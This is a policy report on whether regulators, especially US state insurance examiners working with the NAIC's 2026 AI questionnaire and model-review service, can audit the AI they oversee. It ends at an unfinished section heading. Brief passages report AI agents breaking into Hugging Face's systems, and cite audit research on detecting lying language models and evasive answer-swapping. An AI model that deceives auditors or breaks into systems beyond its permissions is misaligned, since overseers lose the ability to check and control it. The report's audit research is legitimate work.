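# Whether sector regulators have the technical capacity to audit the AI they oversee

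## What auditing an AI system takes, and who has the power to do it

A sector regulator is a public body that oversees one industry, such as insurance, banking or medical devices. It licenses firms or products, writes rules, checks whether firms follow them and penalises those that do not. As firms have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to price insurance, approve loans and read medical scans, these regulators have become responsible for overseeing it, mostly under laws older than the technology. They can examine the AI, but people disagree about whether they have the staff, skills and access to do so well.

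Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, dates modern American regulation by specialists to 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission because courts and legislatures could no longer handle the railroads. Caputo argues that an agency needs expertise to govern a complicated technology, but that the more expert it becomes, the harder it is for courts, legislators and the public to check its work. With AI, a more basic problem is that many regulators may lack the expertise in the first place.

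### Examinations and the powers behind them

The regulator's main instrument is the examination, a formal inspection of a firm backed by legal power to demand documents and answers. Some examinations are scheduled, while others follow complaints or odd figures. Alaska's statute, for example, requires an examination at least once every three years for insurers based in the state, according to *Financial Examinations Standards for Insurers* (2024), a chart of state laws from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Examiners typically decide in advance what to look at, request records from the firm, read them, interview staff and write up findings that the firm must answer.

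Officials at the US bank and credit union regulators told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they usually review AI as part of broader examinations, and only if they identify it as relevant during planning. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the bank regulators consider their existing legal authority generally sufficient, but the credit union regulator disagrees.

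On paper, regulators have very broad authority. The federal statute on national banks lets an examiner make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath (GovInfo). Oklahoma's insurance law requires insurers to give examiners free access to records, including computer recordings, and a company that refuses can lose its licence (Counsel Stack). In a model bulletin on AI that each state may adopt, NAIC (2023) warns insurers to expect questions about any specific AI model and its outcomes, whether or not they have a written AI programme.

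| Sector | Main power over AI |
|---|---|
| US insurance | State examiners can demand records and ask about any AI system an insurer uses, including the decisions it led to |
| US banking | Federal examiners can inspect all of a bank's affairs, and certain services that outside vendors perform for it |
| US medical devices | The Food and Drug Administration reviews many devices, software included, before sale and can inspect manufacturers |
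| European Union | National authorities enforce the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems and can demand documentation; the European Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models |

Several of these arrangements are weakest in their oversight of vendors. Credit unions seldom have the resources to build AI, so they buy it, and their regulator has no power to examine the companies that sell it. In 2015, GAO asked Congress to consider granting that power, but Congress had not done so by February 2025. Insurance commissioners depend partly on contracts. The NAIC bulletin suggests that insurers include audit rights and cooperation with regulators in their vendor agreements, "where appropriate and available". In Europe, a 2026 regulation revised the schedule for several of the AI Act's high-risk obligations, as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues,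 2026) notes.

### Process review, model testing and outcome testing

An examiner with full legal authority can use it for process review, which means checking a firm's AI policies, records and controls without running the model. The examiner needs an inventory of models, a description of each model's purpose and the data that went into it, validation reports, and the minutes of whoever approved it. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) describes audits of this type as predominantly qualitative. An experienced examiner or lawyer can do much of the work if they know enough statistics to notice a weak validation report. Process review can uncover unlisted models, missing tests and decisions for which nobody is responsible, but it cannot establish that a model works. A firm may have complete records for a model that misjudges claims, whose errors its validators missed because they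 tested it on the wrong data.

Much existing supervision takes this form, including bank regulators' guidance on model risk and the AI questionnaire that state insurance regulators introduced in 2026. Under the NAIC bulletin, commissioners likewise expect every insurer to maintain a written programme of governance and controls, but only encourage testing for errors and bias.

In model testing, the regulator or someone working for it runs or rebuilds the model, or inspects its data and code. This requires the model itself or a live connection to it, documentation, often the training data, and a secure place to work. It also requires data scientists, software engineers, and someone who knows the industry well enough to write relevant test cases. Testers can find coding errors, variables that stand in for race, and scores that are unreliable in unusual cases. How much they find depends on their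 level of access, since "black-box" tests show only inputs and outputs. Even a thorough laboratory test will miss what happens later at the firm, when employees override the score, change the cut-off or install the vendor's next version.

Outcome testing examines the decisions a model led to, such as claims denied or loans refused. The regulator needs one clean record per decision, with the result, the relevant facts of the case and, for a fairness test, the group the person belongs to. A statistician and an industry specialist can do the test together. Because it examines only decisions, the test will detect harm whether it came from the model, the data or the staff who used both, but it will not identify the cause. The records also leave out people whom the firm discouraged from applying. No one can test outcomes until the model has been used, which matters for a medical device awaiting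 approval.

In *Auditing large language models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) similarly divide audits into those of the company, the model and the applications that others build on it. They argue that auditors must combine all three, because they can use the findings of one audit to decide where to look in the next. They leave open who should carry out the audits and who should make sure that the findings lead to action. Both questions are contested for sector regulators, as is the prior question of whether they need to test models at all or can rely on checking how firms govern them.

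### A worked outcome test

Suppose a state regulator suspects that an insurer's claims model treats two groups of policyholders differently. The insurer approves 90% of claims from one group and 87% from the other. To tell a real gap from chance, the regulator first fixes two error rates. At 5% significance, it accepts a one-in-twenty risk of raising an alarm when no difference exists. At 80% power, it has a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of decisions it needs from each group is then

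n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1−p1) + p2(1−p2)] / (p1−p2)²

where p1 and p2 are the two approval rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal curve that correspond to the chosen significance and power. The square bracket measures the random scatter in the decisions. With the figures above,

n = 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.1131) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,770

or about 3,540 decisions in all. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, small gaps are expensive to detect: 90% against 80% would take about 200 decisions per group, and 90% against 89% nearly 15,000. A spreadsheet does the sum in a moment, and a large insurer has the claims.

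Getting clean data is much harder, as audits of hiring software in New York City show. The city's Local Law 144 requires employers who use such software to commission a yearly "bias audit", which compares selection rates by sex and race. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find and reported that 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants. To see how much the missing data could change the results, they used a common rule of thumb that treats a group's selection rate as suspect if its ratio to the highest group's rate is below four-fifths. If all the applicants with missing data belonged to whichever group was being assessed, 70% of the published ratios could have fallen below four-fifths. On the milder assumption that these applicants resembled the known ones, the share was 28%.

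The same problem would undermine the insurance example. Suppose the insurer also has 177 claims from people whose group it does not know, fewer than 5% of the total. If all 177 were denied claims from the better-treated group, that group's approval rate would drop from 90% to about 82%, and the gap would reverse. This is an extreme case, and Gerchick and colleagues concede that their own upper limit is too, but a lawyer for the insurer would raise it.

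The regulator then has to explain the gap in approval rates. One group may hold cheaper policies with more exclusions, or file more claims with missing paperwork. To compare similar claims, the regulator must split them by policy type, size and region, and each subgroup needs its own sample. The result also depends on the measure used. If one group's approval rate is 87% and the other's is 90%, the ratio is 97%, well above the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule, yet denials are 30% more common in the first group. The regulator must judge which figure describes unfair discrimination, since no formula can determine that.

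All of this assumes that the insurer handed over its real decisions. The experiments in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) bear on when a regulator needs to see inside a model. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes, and had a second program estimate how differently each one treated two groups. Seeing more of the classifier's answers reduced the estimate's error by 4 to 10 percentage points, provided the second program was reasonably large. Seeing the classifier's internal workings reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. That fits the arithmetic above, since a gap between averages is already present in the outputs.

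In a second experiment, the developer sometimes cheated by passing off the model's answer to one case as its answer to another. A detector that saw only the final yes or no did no better than chance, however much data it had. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, seeing the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, and seeing its innermost layers added more. These were toy models with five inputs, so the numbers will not carry over to an insurer's system, but a swapped answer there would probably also look like any other answer. Unlike the detector, an insurance regulator can compare the insurer's file with the letters its customers received.

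### What technical capacity consists of

Technical capacity means the people, access, tools, time and money a regulator needs to reach its own judgment of an AI system. Prabhakar and colleagues assess a rule's legal force separately from the resources behind it. This distinction is useful here because a statute can require inspections without providing anyone to carry them out.

Most writers begin with the shortage of qualified people. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), an AI auditor should know statistics, software engineering, business processes, corporate governance and law. Few people know all of these, so an agency has to assemble a team. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a "severe shortage" of federal staff with AI expertise and blames uncompetitive pay. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that the European Union also has to contend with Brussels and the member states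 recruiting from the same small pool at the same time. Training existing examiners helps, and the US financial regulators do it. Some in the industry want this training. Three private-sector organisations told GAO they feared that inexperienced supervisors would burden firms with unwarranted examinations.

A regulator with a legal right to inspect an AI system may still be unable to audit it effectively. Firms claim trade secrecy, vendors fall outside the regulator's authority, and enforcement may be weak. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published AI audits, found that nearly three quarters were internal. It contrasts this with the Medical Device Single Audit Program, an international scheme for inspecting manufacturers, which gives regulators full access to the systems under audit, so commercial secrecy has not prevented inspection in that industry.

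The tools for an audit include computers and testing software, and those that work on one problem may fail on another. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to spot lies by large language models, the systems behind chatbots. With the most data and access, the detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. Auditors can be just as short of time. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the same authors, the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions. The researchers could not query the main model involved. Regulators can buy most of the other things an audit needs, but their funding has to continue after the first year.

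A regulator's power can far exceed its capacity, as it does with New York City's AI hiring law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary of a review by the state comptroller, reports that the department checked 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. Scarce resources were only part of the problem, since the department did not use its own workbook for such checks or consult the city's technology office. Three quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city hotline about hiring tools never reached the department, which more data scientists would not have fixed.

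### Regulatory capture

Lack of capacity also affects whose interests a regulator serves. Regulatory capture is the tendency of a regulator or its staff to serve the regulated industry's interests over the public's. It does not require bribery or even bad faith, and it happens in three main ways.

Money is the most visible source of influence over audits. *Law Proofing the Future* notes that large technology firms have vast lobbying budgets. Money also matters wherever the firm under inspection pays the inspector. In New York, employers choose their own bias auditors. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor graded tools as having "passed" even where demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. The lack of published failures could be a sign of capture, but it could also be because employers with bad results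 kept them off their websites.

The prospect of a job in industry is a less visible influence on examiners. An examiner who hopes to join a bank, or the consultancy that advises it, has a reason not to antagonise either. The temptation is stronger for AI specialists than for most officials because public salaries cannot match private ones. The movement of staff between regulators and industry is usually called the revolving door.

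The remaining route is the regulator's dependence on the firm for information. *Law Proofing the Future* draws on the economic literature on capture to describe how companies offer regulators expertise that is bound up with self-interest. An examiner who cannot run a model has to accept the firm's account of it, and the firm decides which tests to describe. This can bias the examiner's judgment even if nobody lies. The obvious remedies have their own problems. A regulator that hires its experts from the industry adds to the revolving door between them, and one that relies on consultants has to ask who else is paying them.

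## State insurance examiners and the 2026 AI questionnaire

Each American state licenses and regulates its own insurers. State commissioners coordinate through the NAIC, which adopted its model bulletin on AI in December 2023. States then began issuing the bulletin under their own names, some with changes. Connecticut was the third, after Alaska and New Hampshire, according to the legal commentary site JD Supra. The Connecticut Insurance Department (2024) told insurers which documents its examiners might request. It also added an annual certification, according to the law firm Day Pitney (2024). The insurance lawyer Fred Karlinsky told an NAIC working group that 25 states had adopted the bulletin by June 2026, according to NAIC (2026) minutes.

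The bulletin set out what insurers should have ready for an examiner. An NAIC committee then asked its Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group to write a tool that examiners could use to find out where an insurer uses AI and what could go wrong. The group circulated a second version in November 2025 and edited it at a half-day session in December, according to NAIC minutes. Twelve states began a pilot in March 2026. The document, originally called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, was renamed the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement over the summer. It is an optional addition to the handbooks that examiners already follow.

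The NAIC released version 5.0 of the questionnaire at the end of August and planned two more drafts before a vote at the autumn national meeting (NAIC, 2026). It is not yet clear whether the commissioners held that vote, and the later drafts may differ in detail from the August one.

### The four exhibits

Insurance departments mainly examine how an insurer treats its customers (a market conduct examination) and whether it can pay its claims (a financial examination). Examiners can use the Supplement in either. It consists of four questionnaires, Exhibits A to D, which the insurer fills in. An auto insurer filling them in might have a pricing formula, a program that estimates repair costs from photographs, and a tool that summarises claim files for its staff.

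In Exhibit A, the insurer enters the number of AI systems it uses, and the number it introduced recently, for each of 13 areas of business, from marketing to reinsurance. It then counts the models that directly affect consumers and those that could have a material effect on its finances, and divides both counts into generalised linear models, generative or agentic models, and everything else. A generalised linear model, or GLM, is a statistical formula that adds or multiplies factors such as a driver's age to predict an outcome such as the chance of an accident. Generative models produce text or images, and agentic models carry out a series of steps without a person approving each one.

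The auto insurer would enter its pricing formula as a GLM and its photograph program as "other", both with a direct effect on consumers. The summary tool is harder to classify. Under the draft's definitions, an AI system has a direct consumer impact if it makes a decision or suggests one to a person, and a system that only supplies information is "support". The insurer could therefore leave the tool out of the consumer columns, even though a summary that omits a doctor's note might lead an adjuster to deny a claim.

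Examiners use the table to request an inventory of models, the insurer's own risk rating for each, and an explanation of how it arrived at the ratings. They can then stop if the insurer uses little AI, if it uses AI only where the risk is low, or if the AI is unrelated to the examination. The draft sets no other stopping point. In its example, an examiner reviewing claims practices finds that the company's AI falls outside that subject and returns to the ordinary handbook.

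Exhibit B covers the insurer's AI programme, the policies and controls called for in the model bulletin. The examiner can choose between an essay version and a checklist. In the essay version, the insurer describes who maintains the programme, what the board hears about it, and whether the people who validate a model are independent of those who built it. For systems that directly affect consumers, the insurer also explains whether a person reviews the output, how it finds and corrects errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. In the checklist version, the insurer cites the document and page that cover each of 16 subjects. Regulators added the page-number requirement after the pilot began so that examiners could look up the passage behind each answer.

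Exhibit C covers individual high-risk models. Our auto insurer might fill one in for its photograph program, giving the version, the vendor, the date it went into use and whether the insurer can modify it. The insurer also describes the model's limitations and its tests for accuracy, unfair discrimination and drift (the decay of a model's performance as conditions change). It gives the date of the last test and any action regulators have taken on the model.

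Exhibit D lists 24 types of data, including aerial imagery, criminal convictions, job history, social media and voice analysis, and has a line for anything the regulator wants to add. The insurer explains how its model uses each type and whether the data came from inside the company or from a vendor. This can help an examiner spot a variable that might stand in for race. The insurer does not hand over the data itself, but the examiner may later ask for a data dictionary, which defines each field.

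Examiners use the answers to plan the rest of the examination, including which procedures to carry out, when, and how thoroughly.

### Relying on the insurer's own account

All four exhibits let regulators review an insurer's process, based on the insurer's own account of its models. They do not collect the records needed to test outcomes, so a regulator would have to request claim decisions separately to compare approvals between groups. Insurers describe their discrimination testing in Exhibit C, but the form has no field for the results.

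The insurer also has much influence over which models the examiner sees in detail. It sets the criteria for high risk, and the regulator may let it choose the threshold for a material financial effect if it explains the choice. The draft takes its definition of materiality from the handbook for financial examiners, which defines it as a dollar amount large enough to change an examiner's view of the company's finances. This is a poor measure of harm to customers. If a claims model underpaid 2,000 drivers by $300 each, the total would be $600,000, which could be far below the threshold a large insurer chooses. The model should still appear in the consumer columns of Exhibit A, but it might never reach Exhibit C, because the draft makes materiality one factor in deciding which models are high risk.

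The definition of "adverse consumer outcome" has a similar weakness. It means a decision that harms a consumer in a way that violates insurance standards, so an insurer that believes its model is lawful can report that it expects no such outcomes, even though the examiner is trying to find out whether that belief is correct.

Even a candid insurer may give an incomplete answer. Karlinsky warned the working group that companies may not be able to identify all their AI models. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, told the group in August that the answer he hears most consistently about governance is that "a human is in the loop". He said that most of what he knows about governance comes from conversation and that he had not seen much documentation. He suggested looking for a case in which a reviewer overruled the system, or for what the company did when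 monitoring turned up a problem. In Exhibit B the insurer explains how it resolves errors in general, but the August draft has no request for an actual case. An examiner could ask for one without knowing any data science, and it would probably be better evidence than another policy document of whether the insurer's controls work in practice.

Departments still have good reason to start with a written questionnaire. They cannot test a model they don't know about, and they have no reason to assign scarce specialists to a chatbot that gives out office hours. If examiners use Exhibit A to pick two or three models and then obtain the decisions those models led to, the insurer's self-assessment matters much less. Examiners already have the legal power to do this, and the Supplement leaves the decision to each state.

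### How twelve states used it

The pilot states were California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some added the questionnaire to an already planned examination, and others sent it on its own. Each state could change the questions. By June, according to Coral Manning, a Wisconsin regulator, some states were reviewing answers to the first two exhibits and at least one had reached Exhibit C, while others were waiting for an examination to begin before sending anything. Pilot states with an interest in the same insurance group coordinated to avoid sending duplicate requests.

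The working group named the participating states, but its June and August minutes do not include the number of companies that took part or any report of a faulty or discriminatory model. Examiners may have found some, but their work is normally confidential. The regulators did report problems with the questionnaire. Companies were unsure what counted as material, and the pilot version did not distinguish clearly between an AI system and the models inside it. It also left several requests implicit, including the one for a model inventory, which the August draft spells out. Nicole Crockett of Florida told the August meeting that the pilot had been effective and credited the collaboration between states.

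As part of that collaboration, pilot regulators met on weekly calls and received several training sessions on data science, compliance and governance, with more to follow over the summer. According to NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026), Mary Block, a Vermont regulator, told the parent committee that states were using the pilot to learn about AI as well as to improve the form. The training is encouraging, but it also suggests that many examiners were not ready to judge a validation report when the pilot began.

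Much of the expertise in the working group's public sessions came from people who do business with insurers. The June panel consisted of a consultant from Deloitte and lawyers from two firms, and Microsoft briefed the parent committee in August. Regulators need to hear from people who have seen how insurers use AI, and the speakers were often frank about the industry's weaknesses. But they were describing good governance to the officials who will examine their clients. A consumer representative, Eric Ellsworth, raised a problem the panel had not: when several departments and vendors each run part of a process, a customer may find nobody who understands enough of it to fix a mistake.

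California wanted more information than the pilot provided. In November, it was asking insurers about their use of AI and planning a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

### What the industry objected to

Trade groups for life, health, property, mutual and reinsurance companies criticised the pilot before it started. In a joint letter of December 2025, quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, they called it one-sided because regulators could choose whether to take part and companies could not. They complained that it had no fixed duration and might begin before they could comment on the final version of the tool. They also feared that regulators would penalise companies for what the pilot uncovered.

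The working group addressed some of these complaints by scheduling the pilot to run through September and planning two rounds of public comment before any vote. Its chair, Commissioner Nathan Houdek of Wisconsin, replied to the complaints about scope in March, saying that the wording would stay broad so that states could collect as much information as possible and that the group might narrow it later, according to NAIC (2026). The group did not make the pilot voluntary, which was sensible because the insurers most likely to volunteer are those with the best records.

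Penalties are a harder problem. An examiner who discovers that a model has been denying valid claims cannot reasonably ignore it just because the form was a draft, and the August version does not promise that examiners will ignore such findings. Yet insurers that fear penalties will have their lawyers write the answers. Mondaq, a legal and business commentary website, published advice that companies treat a pilot request as effectively an early examination, and also as a chance to shape the rules. Regulators therefore probably received answers that were more careful than candid.

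The most detailed criticism came in July from the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), whose members hold 93% of the US life insurance industry's assets. The August draft met some of ACLI's requests but not others.

| What ACLI asked for in July | What the August draft contains |
|---|---|
| Leave out GLMs and similar transparent models | Includes GLMs, but in their own columns |
| Delete Exhibit D, or limit it to high-risk systems | Keeps Exhibit D, and encourages regulators to tailor it |
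| Let companies give several states the same answers | Regulators "may accept" an earlier submission if it is still current |
| State how regulators will protect confidential answers | Promises confidentiality under the law of the state that asks |
| Drop legal work and services to agents from Exhibit A | Lists neither |
| Limit "other" uses to those affecting consumers or finances | Uses nearly the same wording that ACLI proposed |

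The dispute over GLMs matters most. ACLI argued that insurers and regulators understand these models well, that other supervision may already cover them, and that including them would add much reporting for little benefit. It cited an analysis in which the European Union's insurance supervisor attributed the risks of GLMs mainly to governance and business practices rather than model structure. The working group answered in the August draft that GLMs, like other machine learning, can cause unfair discrimination. Both points are true. A simple formula that relies on postcode can treat groups as unequally as a neural network can. But an examiner can read the weights in a GLM and recalculate a premium by hand, so excluding GLMs from the questionnaire would remove the models that a department with few specialists is best able to check.

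Recent events supported the insurers' concerns about confidentiality. The NAIC suffered a cybersecurity incident in the summer of 2026, and Florida's commissioner, Michael Yaworsky, then asked for a security review of a planned NAIC portal where insurers would report breaches. The Supplement does not depend on that portal, but the incident is unlikely to have reassured insurers about sending complete inventories of their models to several states with different secrecy laws.

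Consistency between states is also difficult because each state can customise the questions. This lets an examiner ask health and car insurers different questions, but an insurer operating in all 12 pilot states could receive 12 versions. ACLI wanted the draft to mark which questions belong to market conduct examinations and which to financial ones. Mary Jane Wilson-Bilik, one of the lawyers on the June panel, asked whether one tool could serve both. The definition of materiality suits a financial examination much better than a consumer one, which suggests that her doubt was justified.

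Vendors remain a gap in oversight because an insurer can name its vendor in Exhibit C and describe its own tests, yet may know little about how the model works. Another NAIC working group has drafted a registration scheme for companies that supply data and models for property and casualty insurance. In August, its chair reported 11 comment letters, which included objections that vendors would have to certify compliance they could not control and that the states' confidentiality protections were inadequate.

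### Rules that make insurers test their own models

A questionnaire can only collect descriptions of tests that an insurer chose to run, but some states require more. Karlinsky told the working group that Colorado and New York had implemented bias testing with annual attestations, in which an insurer declares that it has complied.

Colorado's rules follow from a 2021 law against unfair discrimination through outside consumer data, such as credit or purchasing records. The state began with life insurers and later extended its rules to auto insurers. JD Supra reported that by early 2024 the state had adopted one regulation and was likely to adopt others requiring insurers to test their use of such data. Wilson-Bilik told the June meeting that a separate Colorado law requires companies to appoint a trained person with authority to override important automated decisions.

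New York's 2024 circular letter, which covers underwriting and pricing, sets out the state insurance regulator's reading of existing law. Under the letter, an insurer should check whether its AI or outside data has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If so, it should ask whether a legitimate reason explains the effect, and then look for a less discriminatory method that would meet the same need. The first step is mostly statistical, but the others require judgment about insurance, and the insurer makes that judgment about its own product.

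In December 2026, Connecticut proposed its own rules requiring insurers to keep testing their AI and have mechanisms to halt its unauthorised actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). Repeated testing makes sense because a system can change after its approval even when the model stays the same. Imsirovic gave the working group an example from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When its testers gave models ten times the computing budget on simulated cyberattacks, performance rose by 59% with no retraining. An insurer could similarly change what its system does by giving it more attempts, better tools or wider permissions.

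The power to halt an AI system matters most for agents that pay claims or alter policies. Imsirovic said that insurers' agents were mostly in early pilots, so the requirement would come before their use is common. An examiner can easily check compliance by asking the insurer to stop the system during a visit and show what happened to the transactions in progress.

Fairness tests are much harder to check, as a small change to the earlier claims example shows. Insurers often do not know their customers' race, so a tester has to estimate it, typically from surnames and addresses. Suppose the two groups are the same size, their true approval rates are 90% and 87%, and the estimate puts one person in five in the wrong group, regardless of how the insurer decided their claim. The measured rates become

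0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 87% = 89.4%

0.8 × 87% + 0.2 × 90% = 87.6%

The gap has shrunk from 3 points to 1.8. At the same significance level and power, the tester now needs about 4,900 decisions per group instead of 1,770. An insurer that tested 2,000 per group could honestly report that it found no significant difference, and sign its attestation, even though the real gap remained.

To catch this, the department has to ask how the insurer estimated race, how often the estimate is wrong and how many decisions it tested. A lawyer or a traditional examiner could learn to ask those questions, but judging the answers takes a statistician. Under Connecticut's proposal, new results would keep arriving. A state without a statistician can hire a contract examiner or turn to the specialists that the NAIC shares among its members.

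## Who reviews insurers' models: a shared team and hired examiners

According to the NAIC's annual survey, the *Insurance Department Resources Report* (2021), insurance departments in the American states and territories had the equivalent of 10,857 full-time employees at the end of 2020. They included 602.5 financial examiners, 207.5 market conduct examiners and 259 actuaries, who use statistics to price insurance and estimate future claims. Another 680 people worked for the departments under contract or on loan from other agencies. The survey has categories for programmers and network staff but none for data scientists, so it doesn't show how many people could test a machine-learning model.

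The departments oversaw 5,929 insurers based in the United States and completed 1,588 company examinations that year. California, New York and Texas employed 108 of the 259 actuaries, while 13 states reported none below supervisory level. Seventeen states had no market conduct examiners, including Florida, Iowa, Virginia and Wisconsin, which later took part in piloting the AI questionnaire. Some of these states do similar work with other staff; Virginia, for example, had 19 market conduct analysts.

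| Department, end of 2020 | All staff | Financial examiners | Market conduct examiners | Actuaries | Contract staff, all roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1,451 | 71 | 8 | 30 | 14 |
| California | 1,417 | 10 | 30.5 | 39 | 20 |
| New York | 742 | 98 | 27 | 39 | 91 |
| Wisconsin | 124 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Delaware | 107 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 131 |
| Maine | 71 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wyoming | 26 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

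The numbers are six years old, and some departments have grown since. New Hampshire had 85 staff in 2020, and the New Hampshire Insurance Department's *The 173rd Annual Report* (2024) lists 91 full-time and two part-time positions. But extra posts do not necessarily bring technical skill. The Wisconsin Legislature's *Financial and Market Regulation Positions*, a budget paper, describes a bill to add five financial examiners, all at entry level. In Wisconsin, two sections with 15 examiners between them review companies' IT systems, and they also handle licensing and complex transactions.

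Departments' pay varies as much as their size. In 2020, Oklahoma's salary range for actuaries was $52,300 to $57,400, while Minnesota's was $137,537 to $196,794. The states collected $29 billion from the insurance industry that year, and the departments' combined budgets for fiscal 2022 were almost $1.7 billion. Legislatures could therefore pay for more specialists, although they use most of the insurance revenue for other things. A department that cannot persuade its legislature to do so can borrow expertise from the NAIC or hire it from private firms.

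### One pricing model, reviewed for many states

In 2018, the NAIC's executive committee told its managers to find out what skills and how many people the association would need to help states review predictive models. The managers recommended building expertise gradually. The following year, existing staff and a consulting actuary designed a review process, a contract for states to sign and a confidential database of reports. A draft NAIC manual (2025) describes how the service works.

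The NAIC does not publish a list of the states participating in its model review service, but Maine's agreement became public when the task force overseeing the service circulated it for comment. If an auto insurer files a new pricing model in Maine, a state official first searches the database to see whether another state has already requested a review of it. If none has, the official collects the supporting documents from the insurer and sends the NAIC a request. The NAIC replies within two business days with a completion date, and Maine can accept the date or withdraw the request.

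The team has to ration its time. Under the draft manual, it reviews models only from the 20 largest insurance groups and from vendors licensed or operating in at least ten states. It makes occasional exceptions, such as for an unusual method from a smaller company. A state can submit two new models a month. Each takes up to three places in the queue, one for the first review and two for the insurer's replies. The team also keeps at least four places a month free for states whose laws require a quick answer to a filing, often within 30 days.

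Reviewers then work through a checklist for the type of model. The NAIC's *2026 Proposed Charges* (2025), a set of papers for the same task force, includes revised checklists. For a GLM, the insurer explains what the model predicts and whether it accounts for anything besides the expected cost of claims. The insurer lists every variable with its source and possible values, discloses known errors in the data, and gives the form of the equation. It also explains how it split its data to test the model on cases not used to build it.

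The checklist also requires a plausible reason why each variable would affect insurance risk. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), a trade group, objected that insurers choose variables because they correlate with losses, and that asking for a "rational explanation" would introduce subjective bias. All five people who commented on this objection in the margin of the draft wanted to keep the requirement. They were right, because an insurer that has to explain the connection may notice that a variable stands in for race or income.

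The team works mostly from documents. The insurer holds the full dataset and guarantees to keep it for at least seven years. NAMIC complained about a request for 100 anonymised sample records and suggested ten, and the revised checklist lists ten records among the items reviewers need only sometimes. A reviewer can see from ten records what the data looks like, but cannot tell whether the insurer fitted the model badly. The review is much more technical than anything in the AI questionnaire, but it stops well short of rebuilding the model.

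The team's report lists unanswered questions in order of priority. Maine decides which to send to the insurer as formal objections, and the team aims to review the answers within 30 days of receiving them. If important questions remain, the state arranges a call with the company. The NAIC then puts its report in the database, where regulators in every state that has signed the agreement can read it and upload their own reviews.

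Maine alone decides whether the model complies with its law. The NAIC team does not recommend approving or rejecting a model, or any variable in it. It also doesn't test whether the model correlates with characteristics that insurers may not legally use, or has a disparate impact on protected groups. Reviewers only sometimes need the insurer's description of how it met state rules on unfair discrimination. A department with two actuaries therefore gets expert help with the statistics of pricing but has to investigate discrimination, often the harder job, by itself.

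States pay nothing for reviews, except that a state that uses a report in a hearing must reimburse the NAIC's reasonable expenses for helping it. The NAIC pays the other costs from its general budget. According to its *Budget* page, the association has proposed spending $204.1 million in 2027 against operating revenue of $191.5 million, and it names AI among the growing demands on regulators. State regulators govern the association, and industry representatives take part in its budget discussions. An insurer cannot choose its reviewers or withhold a fee from them, so they face less direct commercial pressure than an auditor the insurer hires.

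The draft manual does not set a size for the team. The task force is supposed to compare the queue with the available staff every quarter and ask for more people if working more efficiently is not enough. Some states sign the agreement only as a precaution. The manual's example is that a state's expert on models might resign, so some departments apparently have just one.

### Objections to the shared review

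NAMIC reported that its members generally found NAIC reviews slower than the states' own. The manual lists target turnaround times, not actual ones, so it does not show whether they are right. But a state with a 30-day limit could easily run out of time if the team needs most of a month to review the insurer's replies, unless state law allows an extension.

The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA), whose members write 67% of the country's property and casualty insurance, criticised the focus on large groups. It argued that big companies can hire skilled modellers, while smaller ones may use poor models that nobody at the NAIC will see. It suggested choosing models partly by customer complaints or by the lead regulator's rating of the insurer's governance. Large insurers affect more customers, and more states can reuse a report on a national company. But complaints would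 be a useful additional criterion, because a small state may have no actuary to review the local insurers that the NAIC leaves out.

Allstate asked to be told when the team was reviewing one of its filings and to receive a copy of the report. It also asked for more discussion early on, which seems sensible because a phone call can clear up a misread table faster than a formal objection.

APCIA's most interesting complaint concerned newer kinds of model. A regulator can read a single decision tree as a series of if-then rules, but APCIA pointed out that insurers generally use methods such as random forests, which combine the results of hundreds or thousands of trees. It doubted that anyone would learn much from a printout of every tree. It concluded that regulators should request less technical detail and concentrate on how companies validate and use their models. Regulators could instead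 conclude that if they cannot understand a model from documents, they have more reason to run it. Regulators have some time to prepare, because most pricing models for cars and homes are still GLMs, according to the revised checklists.

NAMIC, which was also hoping for faster approvals, urged the states to rebuild their own staff because the states hold the legal authority. Its argument is sound whatever its motive, since an official needs to know some statistics to judge whether the NAIC's questions matter and whether the insurer has answered them. The task force teaches this through webinars on predictive models, which it calls its Book Club. Some states already have people who can contribute. An actuarial analyst in Minnesota, for instance, asked why the checklist for neural networks called for a table of correct and incorrect predictions for only one of the datasets that insurers set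 aside for testing.

### Contract examiners

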